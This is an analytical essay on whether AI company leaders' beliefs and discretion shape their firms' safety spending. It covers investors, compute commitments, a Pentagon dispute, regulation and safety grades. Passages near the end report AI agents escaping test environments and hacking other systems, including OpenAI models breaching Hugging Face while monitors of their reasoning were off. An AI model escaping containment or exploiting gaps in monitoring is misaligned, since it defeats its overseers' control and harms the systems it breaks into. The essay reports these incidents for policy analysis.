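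Departures can also weaken safety work at the company people leave. Suppose that 20 of a developer's 100 researchers want more safety work, and ten of those 20 resign in protest. The proportion who want it falls from 20% to 11%, and the leader faces fewer critics. When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, they created a competitor more concerned with safety, but OpenAI lost several senior people who might have argued for caution.

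In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. The statement contains no threat to resign. OpenAI's staff did threaten to resign in 2023, to get their chief executive back. Scarce researchers can therefore push the resources for safety up or down, depending on what they want and whether they act together.

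### Investors who are also suppliers

Microsoft's double role as investor and supplier is not unusual. Zinner (2026) points out in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Anthropic's suppliers of computing power are also among its shareholders and lenders. Amazon's and Google's shares carry no votes, but both companies can still influence Anthropic because they provide the computers it runs on.

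The dependence between OpenAI and Microsoft is mutual. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, so it diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams and took on what he called "a massive dependency on OpenAI". A supplier in that position can threaten to withdraw, but it would lose a great deal by withdrawing.

One of Anthropic's suppliers is also a direct rival. SpaceX, xAI's owner, agreed to rent computing clusters to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude* reports that the terms SpaceX disclosed in May 2026 allowed either side to leave with 90 days' notice. SpaceX could therefore remove a large part of Anthropic's capacity within three months. Anthropic has reduced the risk by renting from several companies that use different kinds of chips.

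It is unclear whether investors and suppliers push AI developers to devote more or fewer resources to safety. Microsoft's main aim in 2023 was to keep OpenAI's team together and away from Google. Its efforts restored OpenAI's leader without settling how much he should spend on safety. Investors generally want growth, but they also stand to lose money if a serious accident ruins the company. A cloud supplier earns the same whether a developer uses its computers to test a model's safety or to train a more capable one.

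### Computing bills to 2045

Anthropic rents most of its computing power, but long contracts can narrow its leaders' choices just as heavy investment in plant and equipment can. Its purchase and lease obligations total $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), which draws on the version of Anthropic's prospectus filed on 10 November. The yearly averages below are calculated from the article's figures.

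| Period | Obligations | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | About $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | About $30 billion |

Anthropic owes at least $276.2 billion of this to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz. A full year at that rate would bring in about $67 billion, slightly less than the obligations due in the next twelve months. Anthropic told investors in the prospectus that it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

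Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before its listing raised more, so the bills are not an emergency. For the next year or two, this spare cash may offset much of the contracts' effect on its leaders' discretion. Its finances look much tighter from late 2027 to 2030 unless revenue keeps growing quickly.

Fixed costs also make the rest of the budget more sensitive to a fall in revenue. Zinner reports that Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If revenue then fell by a fifth while those costs stayed the same, the money left for everything else, including salaries, would fall from 45% of the original revenue to 25%, a cut of 44%. Safety researchers would then compete with sales staff for a much smaller budget.

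If customers use less computing capacity than Anthropic has committed to pay for, safety researchers can use the rest at almost no extra cost. A shortage of customers could therefore leave safety teams with more computing power but fewer staff. The commitments push the company to grow faster, but they could either increase or reduce the resources for safety work.

Anthropic's leaders chose this constraint, unlike those that regulation imposes. Amodei said in December 2025 that the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will earn. If it buys too little, customers may go to competitors, and if it buys too much, it may be unable to pay. He said Anthropic plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, one it expects to beat about nine times out of ten. The contracts therefore reflect his and his colleagues' beliefs about future demand, and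 will limit whoever runs the company in 2030, even someone with quite different beliefs.

### Rivals

Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that its business plan depends on "closing the loop", the company's term for using AI to build better AI. The company also claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A prospectus is a poor guide to how severe this competitive pressure is, because a company can be sued for leaving out a risk and so has good reason to list every one its lawyers can identify. But Amodei's conduct also suggests that the pressure is real.

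In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) called for developers to improve their models more slowly. He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, developers in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that the second needs the whole industry, and that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

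A simple game shows why a leader with complete voting control might behave like this. The invented scores below measure how good each outcome is for one developer's leader.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows down | 8 | 1 |
| Developer races | 10 | 4 |

This leader does better by racing whatever the rival does. Racing scores 10 rather than 8 if the rival slows down, and 4 rather than 1 if the rival races. If the rival has the same scores, both race and get 4, although both would get 8 if they slowed down together. Suppose a second leader thinks the technology so dangerous that racing ahead of a cautious rival is worth only 6 to her, less than the 8 she gets if both slow down. She would slow down if she could be sure the rival would too. If the rival races, she still races, and an observer could not tell her from the first leader. Her belief affects the company's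 speed only once there is an agreement she trusts.

Amodei would probably say that he is in the second leader's position. In his November essay he proposed that legislation include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. Such a law would restrict what Anthropic's business plan relies on, but it would restrict competitors too. Amodei also argues against a pause, on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. So his unwillingness to slow down alone comes partly from his beliefs about rivals, and a leader who worried less about those states might accept falling behind.

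In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) takes a less sympathetic view. He describes the industry as a handful of "unencumbered" companies racing for market share and investors' money, and thinks they should not regulate themselves. He also points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. This matters because the leading company has the most room to slow down before anyone overtakes it.

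Competition with rivals mostly leads developers to put fewer resources into safety, because time and computing power used for safety cannot go toward building a better product. The competition for recruits that Amodei describes leads them to put in more, but only for practices that outsiders can see.

### Customers

Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. Many can reduce their use or cancel with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in contracted revenue it had not yet earned, less than a sixth of its computing obligations due in the year from October. It now offers discounts to customers who commit to minimum spending over several years, which would make its income more predictable.

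Customers can leave, and some have. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz links to users' dislike of several Claude models and the strength of OpenAI's competing model, Astra. The slowdown was a warning rather than a crisis, since revenue still grew 45% in three months.

Whether customers want safer models depends on the kind of safety. A bank may pay more for a model that doesn't leak data or act without permission, which would justify the developer spending more on those problems. The same bank has little reason to pay for research on whether models might one day escape human control, since most of the benefit would go to other people. It may also object to safeguards that block legitimate work. Customers therefore push developers to spend more on the kinds of safety they notice themselves, but could push spending on other kinds up or down.

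### The dispute with the defence department

The US defence department (now called the Department of War), an Anthropic customer, tried to force the company to drop its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but kept these bans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) summarises what followed. Pete Hegseth, the department's head, met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused. In early March, Hegseth declared that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days. President Trump had already announced that he was directing all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology.

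Anthropic sued the government. In August, a federal court in California largely sided with the company and found that the government had violated its right to free speech by retaliating against it (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). But on 25 September, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld a separate designation under a 2018 procurement law by two votes to one.

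The majority held that the government need not show bad motives, because the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had argued that it had no remote switch for disabling Claude, but the majority replied that the company still shapes the model's behaviour each time it trains a new version. On this reasoning, a developer that might tighten its safeguards in the next version is a less dependable supplier. Judge Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered deceptive sabotage but not a contractor's open enforcement of its own restrictions, and warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the government's terms or risk the same label.

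On 13 October Anthropic asked all the court's judges to rehear the case. On 20 November Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that they probably would, because the full court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling stands in the meantime.

The dispute is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders have latitude of objectives. They refused a demand from their own government and accepted the loss of the government's business, with a stock market listing only months away. Using that latitude can also harm the company. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could damage its reputation however the litigation ends, and that other customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. The government's action pushes developers to drop restrictions on military use. It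 affects safety funding less directly. A company could accept every lawful use and still spend heavily on safety research, but lost sales leave less money for everything.

### Voluntary promises and binding rules

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, pushes in the opposite direction. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Amodei writes that the accord advocated steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators.

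The accord is voluntary, so a company can miss a deadline without breaking the law. Companies that want government contracts may still take it somewhat seriously, since they have seen what happened to Anthropic. The accord will probably increase safety resources most at developers that did not already have safety teams or outside auditors. But if the January standards are lax, a company could meet them with a small team and a friendly auditor.

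The European Union's rules are binding. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (The Next Web, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate would be about $2 billion, which is less than 3% of its computing obligations due in the coming year. Losing all its European customers would probably hurt the company more than the fine.

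The Commission may soon use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's exemption for research covers this kind of testing. If the Commission succeeds, developers will have a stronger reason to spend on containing and testing their models. But the rules set minimum duties and do not require any particular share of the budget for safety, so leaders can still choose how far to exceed the minimum.

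### Free to divide resources, less free to slow down

These leaders are arguably unusually free. Their market is growing rapidly, their products differ and their companies can raise enormous sums, all of which widen discretion in Hambrick and Finkelstein's theory. Several have votes or loyal staff that protect them from dismissal, and few binding rules govern how they develop models. Amodei was able to refuse the defence department and Altman survived his board's attempt to remove him, so it is hard to argue that such leaders merely do what their environment requires.

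The other reading, which seems the better one for decisions about pace, is that competition leaves these leaders little choice. Karpf notes that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's proposal to slow down. One of the three can outvote all his shareholders, and the other two have strong support from their staff, yet Amodei made even his own slowdown depend on coordination. Some of these leaders may not want to slow down at all, whatever they say, but even one who did would have reason to wait for the others.

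A leader has more choice about how to divide staff and computing power than about when to release a model. Rivals and investors see when a model comes out and how good it is, but they usually can't see which team used which computers. In the earlier formula for spending on precaution, discretion (d) might be 0.2 for delaying a model and 0.7 for moving researchers between teams.

The two decisions are connected, however, because giving more resources to safety slows work on capabilities. Suppose a developer raises safety's share of its research computing from 5% to 20%. The share for capabilities then falls from 95% to 80%, a cut of about 16%. If the developer's total computing power doubles every year, capabilities work will have as much computing as before in about three months. A company with a six-month lead could accept that delay and stay ahead, but one with a one-month lead would probably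 lose first place.

Safety work that makes models more reliable would make up some of the lost time, since customers pay for reliability. Leaders' beliefs should therefore be easier to detect in how they divide resources than in how fast they release models. They should be easiest to detect at companies with a large lead or plenty of spare cash.

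## Do AI leaders' beliefs show in what their companies give to safety work?

AI leaders' beliefs show only weakly in what their companies give to safety work, as far as outsiders can tell. Elon Musk has warned that AI could end humanity and can outvote all his fellow shareholders, yet expert reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Anthropic's record fits its founders' beliefs better, although they have dropped what was potentially their most expensive promise. These comparisons are rough because no developer appears to publish audited figures for the staff, computing power and money it gives to making its models safe.

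### What would count against the theory

The theory of discretion predicts that what companies give to safety work follows leaders' beliefs most closely where leaders have the most freedom. It would count against the theory if, of two leaders who were both free to act, the one worried about safety gave less to it than the one who wasn't. The theory also predicts that companies become more alike as shared constraints tighten, so it would be weakened if a strict rule applied to every developer and they still differed as much as before.

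Both tests need a measure of belief that doesn't depend on the safety budget. Inferring from a small safety team that the leader can't really be worried makes the theory impossible to refute. Researchers can instead take leaders' public statements roughly at face value, note their dates, and then look at what the companies did.

### What five leaders have said

| Leader | Earlier statement | Later statement |
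|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | May 2023: signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war | September 2026: developers must improve their models more slowly |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | February 2015: superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence | 2026: endorsed having the option to slow or pause development |
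| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | May 2023: signed the same statement as Amodei | 2026: would support a pause |
| Elon Musk (xAI) | March 2023: signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause | March 2024: put the chance that AI ends humanity at 10–20% |
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | July 2017: called talk of doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible" | July 2025: superintelligence will raise new safety concerns |

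Zuckerberg has clearly sounded the least alarmed, but the other four are hard to rank. Amodei said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". That is higher than Musk's figure, but it could include outcomes well short of extinction. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, January 2026), he wrote that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and may not be mature enough to use it. He also warned against "doomerism", meaning treating disaster as inevitable or thinking about AI in a quasi-religious way.

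A leader could sincerely support a pause without expecting to give anything up. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the pauses that Anthropic, OpenAI and Hassabis support would begin only if several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. None of the proposals defines what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would judge.

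### Grades, headcounts and computing power

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, organised the pause letter that Musk signed. For the July 2026 edition of its index, seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Scores run from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

| Developer | Leader | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 | Existential safety |
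|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | Altman | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis | C | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | D | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| xAI | Musk | D | F | 0.65 | F |

Musk and Zuckerberg have the most votes of the five, but their companies' overall scores are in the opposite order to the one the theory predicts. Both companies failed on existential safety, which covers a company's strategy, monitoring and research for the most extreme risks.

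These grades measure what companies do and disclose, so a company that spent heavily on safety without disclosing it would score badly. Meta answered the institute's survey and xAI didn't, which may explain some of the gap between their grades. The overall grade also covers things like watermarking and user privacy, which have little to do with catastrophic risk.

In its survey, the institute asked each company how many full-time technical staff it had on safety research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but gave no numbers. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number: "10+" people, who work on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting round a model's restrictions.

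In March, Olson (2026) roughly estimated how many safety staff the leading developers had in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Mentat's summary of her column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives the count as about 373 of more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of the safety staff were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves around 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together.

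Mentat points out that the column's figure has no clear definition. Safety staff could include both someone who builds filters against misuse and someone who studies whether models might deceive their developers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* put the number of full-time technical people in the whole field, including nonprofits, at 604. If Olson's 373 all did that kind of work, four companies would employ about 60% of the field. The two counts probably cover different jobs, and neither can easily include an engineer who spends one day a week on safety.

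A headcount also doesn't show how many chips a team can use, and large experiments need a lot of them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the research group estimates the computing power that each large American developer uses for research and development and for inference (running finished models). Safety research would fall mostly within the first category, along with the far larger effort to make models more capable. Amodei was no more precise in his September essay, where he wrote that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks, and he counted informing the public among those efforts.

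### Musk and xAI

The clearest mismatch between what a leader says about AI risk and what his company gives to safety work is Musk's. He was warning about AI years before he founded xAI, and he firmly controls the company. Yet the Future of Life Institute's reviewers saw no evidence of continuing work on existential safety there. They also found that no procedure connects the danger thresholds in xAI's safety framework to decisions about releasing a model, so a model could cross a threshold and still be released.

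The grade may have dropped from a D to an F partly because the new edition of the index added indicators for safety incidents and military use. But two or three people would be a tiny team for a company that spends billions on computing, even if Olson missed several more.

Musk may still be acting on his beliefs. When he launched xAI in July 2023, he argued that the safest AI would be as curious and truth-seeking as possible, because it would find a universe with people in it more interesting than one without. Someone who believes this might care a lot about how xAI trains its models but very little about having a separate safety team. Musk has also sounded resigned, saying in July 2025 that even if AI turned out badly, he would at least like to be alive to see it. A leader who thinks the danger is great but mostly beyond anyone's control has little reason to spend money on reducing it.

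The case is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that alarm predicts spending than against the theory of discretion. A safety budget should depend on what the leader thinks extra safety work would achieve, and leaders say much less about that than about how frightened they are.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years. This is perhaps the most specific promise about safety resources that any large developer has made.

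It was smaller than it sounds, because it was a fifth of a fixed amount. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, has put its computing capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 capacity would be 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of what OpenAI had two years later. ("Secured" may also have included capacity that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, in which case the promise was worth more.)

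The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that its computing budget had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI has not published figures that would confirm or refute these accounts.

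In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that people focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence were "being increasingly marginalized". He estimated that about half of the roughly 30 staff with that focus had left. He also thought that Altman and Greg Brockman had been "consolidating power" since the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman, though he had not seen this firsthand.

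Altman became harder to dismiss after November 2023, and OpenAI's work on the most distant risks then shrank. The old board may have kept this work above the level Altman wanted, which would fit the theory of discretion but not his public statements. Alternatively, demand for ChatGPT may have been growing so fast that any chief executive would have been short of chips. Some researchers also left because they had lost confidence in the company, so the team would have shrunk even if Altman had wanted to keep it.

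OpenAI now has several safety teams, whose work includes interpretability, dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour. Its nonprofit parent has initially committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", with at least $1 billion to follow within a year of March 2026. That money funds outside work and doesn't come from the company's research budget. OpenAI has not said how much of the total is for resilience.

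Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, gives the fullest account of how the safety system has performed since. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified that the committee had formally asked OpenAI to delay two models and met no resistance. But its members are part-time directors, and the campaign found no public evidence that they have their own staff to help oversee the company.

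In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The company's tools for monitoring models' written reasoning were not running on these tests, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

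After the breach, OpenAI slowed some training and promised new safeguards, so it does give up time for safety when a danger is hard to ignore. But it had not updated its main safety policy since April 2025, despite committing to review it every year, and its head of safety systems announced days before the attack that he was leaving. None of this shows how much OpenAI spends on safety, but even a company with 200 safety staff can fail to switch on the monitor it needs.

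### What Anthropic's founders have and have not paid for

Anthropic's founders acted on their views by leaving OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, which is better evidence of their sincerity than what they have written since. Dario Amodei had also worked on AI's risks since 2016, years before he had a company to promote.

Anthropic made its most expensive commitment in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a post on a personal blog, the company promised to pause development if it could no longer keep its models safe. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, removed this commitment and introduced "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that Anthropic publishes and grades itself against. Anthropic defended the removal by arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the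 pace of development.

Investors valued Anthropic at around $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion in the month it withdrew it. A pause had become almost a hundred times as expensive, judged roughly by what investors stood to lose. The founders may have been as worried as before but unwilling to accept the larger potential loss. If so, a leader's ideal level of precaution falls as precaution gets more expensive, whereas the earlier formula assumed it was fixed.

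Anthropic has made other sacrifices. In 2026 it delayed the general release of Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself, until it had built a version with safeguards. It also lost business by refusing to drop its limits on military use. By June the defence department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). But that dispute was about how others may use Claude, not how much Anthropic spends on making it safe.

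*Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its safety positions could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". This is limited evidence that the positions are more than marketing, since prospectuses tend to overstate risks. Anthropic can't easily cite a lack of money as a reason not to slow down on its own, because Mowshowitz puts its cash flow at a positive $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

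Some of Anthropic's own researchers are critical of the company. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* describes the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote in September that the two companies were "gambling with our lives", and Anthropic's head of alignment science publicly agreed with him the next day.

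Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to ask whether the people who can pause a release would keep that authority after the company missed a revenue target. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos does not show whether they would, because its revenue was growing very fast at the time.

Anthropic scored 0.38 points above OpenAI in the index, and OpenAI scored 1.63 points above xAI. If the alarm leaders express about AI explained the scores, the gap between Altman's OpenAI and Musk's xAI should be much smaller. The beliefs of Anthropic's founders probably explain some of its lead over OpenAI, but that lead is modest.

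### Have the companies become more alike?

The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a voluntary system eroding before governments have built a durable replacement. The four companies' leaders hold different views and have very different degrees of control, so their common retreat fits the argument that competition leaves leaders little choice about pace. The companies may also have copied one another, since a promise to stop alone looks less sensible once a rival has withdrawn the same promise.

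The five companies' overall grades, by contrast, spread further apart. They ranged from C+ to D in winter 2025 and from C+ to F the following summer. The theory would predict this for decisions that competition constrains less, such as how many safety researchers to employ, but the grades are too crude to be strong evidence.

Binding rules might lead companies to converge on weak safety commitments. California's AI safety law penalises a developer that breaks its own published framework, which gives every developer a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a new framework to comply with that law and with European rules, and Not For Private Gain describes it as a weaker version of OpenAI's existing policy. The older policy has OpenAI work with third parties on testing, while the new one states only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input".

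The White House accord's deadline of 31 December 2026 will allow a cleaner test. If the accord constrains companies at all, xAI should change the most, since it apparently starts with almost no safety team. If xAI only appoints a few people, either the accord was a weak constraint or the theory's second prediction is wrong.

Congress may go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal bills that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Such a law would probably make companies' release decisions more alike than their research budgets, because a regulator can refuse to approve a model without knowing what the company spent to make it safe.

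### Other reasons to fund safety

Customers pay for the kinds of safety they notice, which could explain some of the differences. Epoch AI found that sales and related work grew from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's job openings over a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. If customer demand were the main reason for safety work, companies should do better on problems that customers notice than on remote ones, and they do. Anthropic got a B- for current harms and a D+ for existential safety, which was the weakest area across the industry. However, existential safety is also the hardest problem, so a company whose leader cared about nothing else might still get a poor grade.

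Safety researchers also choose where to work. A second article in Fortune (2024) called Anthropic the main beneficiary of worried staff, including Leike, leaving other companies. If two companies have equally worried leaders but most safety researchers' friends work at one of them, that company will have the larger safety team, and an outsider will credit its leader for the difference. But researchers also choose an employer partly because of what its leader says and does. To that extent, recruitment is one way a leader's beliefs shape a company, and adjusting for it would hide part of their effect.

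Some leaders may hold beliefs that suit their interests. Musk signed the letter asking for a pause on systems more powerful than OpenAI's best model in the same month that he incorporated xAI, which was far behind OpenAI. Zuckerberg became more willing to discuss the dangers of superintelligence, and more cautious about giving models away, when Meta had commercial reasons to keep its best models to itself. Altman's 2015 warning came ten months before he and others announced OpenAI, so he cannot have adopted the belief to promote the company, though he may have kept it for that reason. Leaders' doubts that a pause by one company would do any good are more suspect, because they arose just as pausing became expensive.

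A worried leader might also sincerely think that staying ahead is the safest course. Suppose safety work makes a company's own models less dangerous but slows the company down, and the chance of a catastrophe depends on who leads the race. Say, for illustration, that this chance is 20% if a rival leads.

| Budget share for safety | Chance of leading | Risk if the company leads | Risk if a rival leads | Total risk |
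|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 10% | 20% | 14.0% |
| 20% | 40% | 6% | 20% | 14.4% |

The total in the first row is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% = 14%. A leader who wanted only to minimise the risk of catastrophe would choose the smaller safety budget. If the risk under a rival were 15% instead of 20%, the totals would be 12.0% and 11.4%, and the same leader would choose the larger budget. The two budgets give the same total risk when the risk under a rival is 18%.

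If the leader becomes twice as worried about everything, so that every risk in the table doubles, the totals become 28.0% and 28.8%, and the smaller budget is still better. In this example, the choice depends on how much more dangerous the leader thinks the rival is and how quickly safety work would erode the company's lead, not on the leader's general level of alarm. This may be why leaders who talk most about catastrophe also talk a lot about irresponsible competitors and authoritarian states. The argument that a company must stay ahead of more dangerous rivals is also convenient for a leader who wants to win, and nobody can tell from the budget whether the leader sincerely believes it.

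### Why six companies are not enough

The earlier calculations showed that detecting an interaction between belief and discretion usually takes hundreds of firms. Only about six American and Chinese developers have leaders who have said enough to compare. The moderation equation has four coefficients, so six companies would leave only two spare observations for judging how well it fits. Adding company age and customer type to the equation would use up both.

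With only six leaders, even a perfect pattern would be weak evidence. Suppose three of them are free to act on their beliefs and three are constrained, and a researcher ranks the leaders in each group by belief and by safety spending. Three leaders can be ranked in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders, so the two rankings would match among the free leaders by chance one time in six. The probability that they match among the free leaders but not among the constrained ones is 1/6 × 5/6, or about 14%, well above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

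The companies are also not independent cases. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, researchers move between all of the companies, and each considers the others' policies when revising its own safety policy. Musk's company also differs from Amodei's in age, customers and competitive position, any of which could explain the gap in their safety work.

### Following one company through a change

A better test would follow a single developer while either its leader or the leader's control changed. Many of the other differences would then stay the same. In the earlier formula, S = (1−d)E + dL, spending on precaution depends on outside pressure (E), the leader's ideal (L) and discretion (d). If only discretion changes, the change in spending is

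ΔS = (L − E) × Δd

Suppose outside pressure alone would produce safety spending of 5% and leaders' discretion rises from 0.5 to 0.7. A leader whose ideal is 20% should raise spending from 12.5% to 15.5%, while one whose ideal is 2% should cut it from 3.5% to 2.9%. Researchers can therefore use the theory to predict both the direction and the size of the change in advance. If only the leader changes, the change in spending equals discretion times the difference between the two leaders' ideals (ΔS = d × ΔL), so the same difference should change spending more at a company where leaders have more discretion.

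The researcher would need to settle four things before the event:

- **The belief:** what the leader has said safety work can achieve and what it is worth giving up for it, from dated statements made before the change.
- **The outcome:** the share of research computing and of technical staff that goes to a fixed list of safety projects, recorded every month. Work that customers pay for should have a separate line.
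- **The comparison:** the same figures from other developers over the same months, to remove changes in outside pressure that affect everybody.
- **The timing:** enough months beforehand to see whether spending was already moving.

Anthropic's listing is an obvious but imperfect test of whether leaders' beliefs affect safety work. The founders gained 50.1% of the general vote while their beliefs presumably stayed the same, but the listing also brought in a lot of money and thousands of new shareholders, and the trust still elects most of the directors. A founder's illness or death would be less connected to the company's plans, though it would remove the founder's skills along with the beliefs. A court ruling that changed the balance of votes at one developer would be a better test than either, because nobody there would have chosen its timing.

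Altman's return in 2023 is the closest case to such a test so far, but nearly every measurement on the list is missing. Outside auditors could collect the missing figures at all six companies in the accord from 2027, if their contracts let them see how the computing power is divided. They would first have to agree on what counts as safety work, because a company that chose its own definition could raise its safety share by renaming a team.
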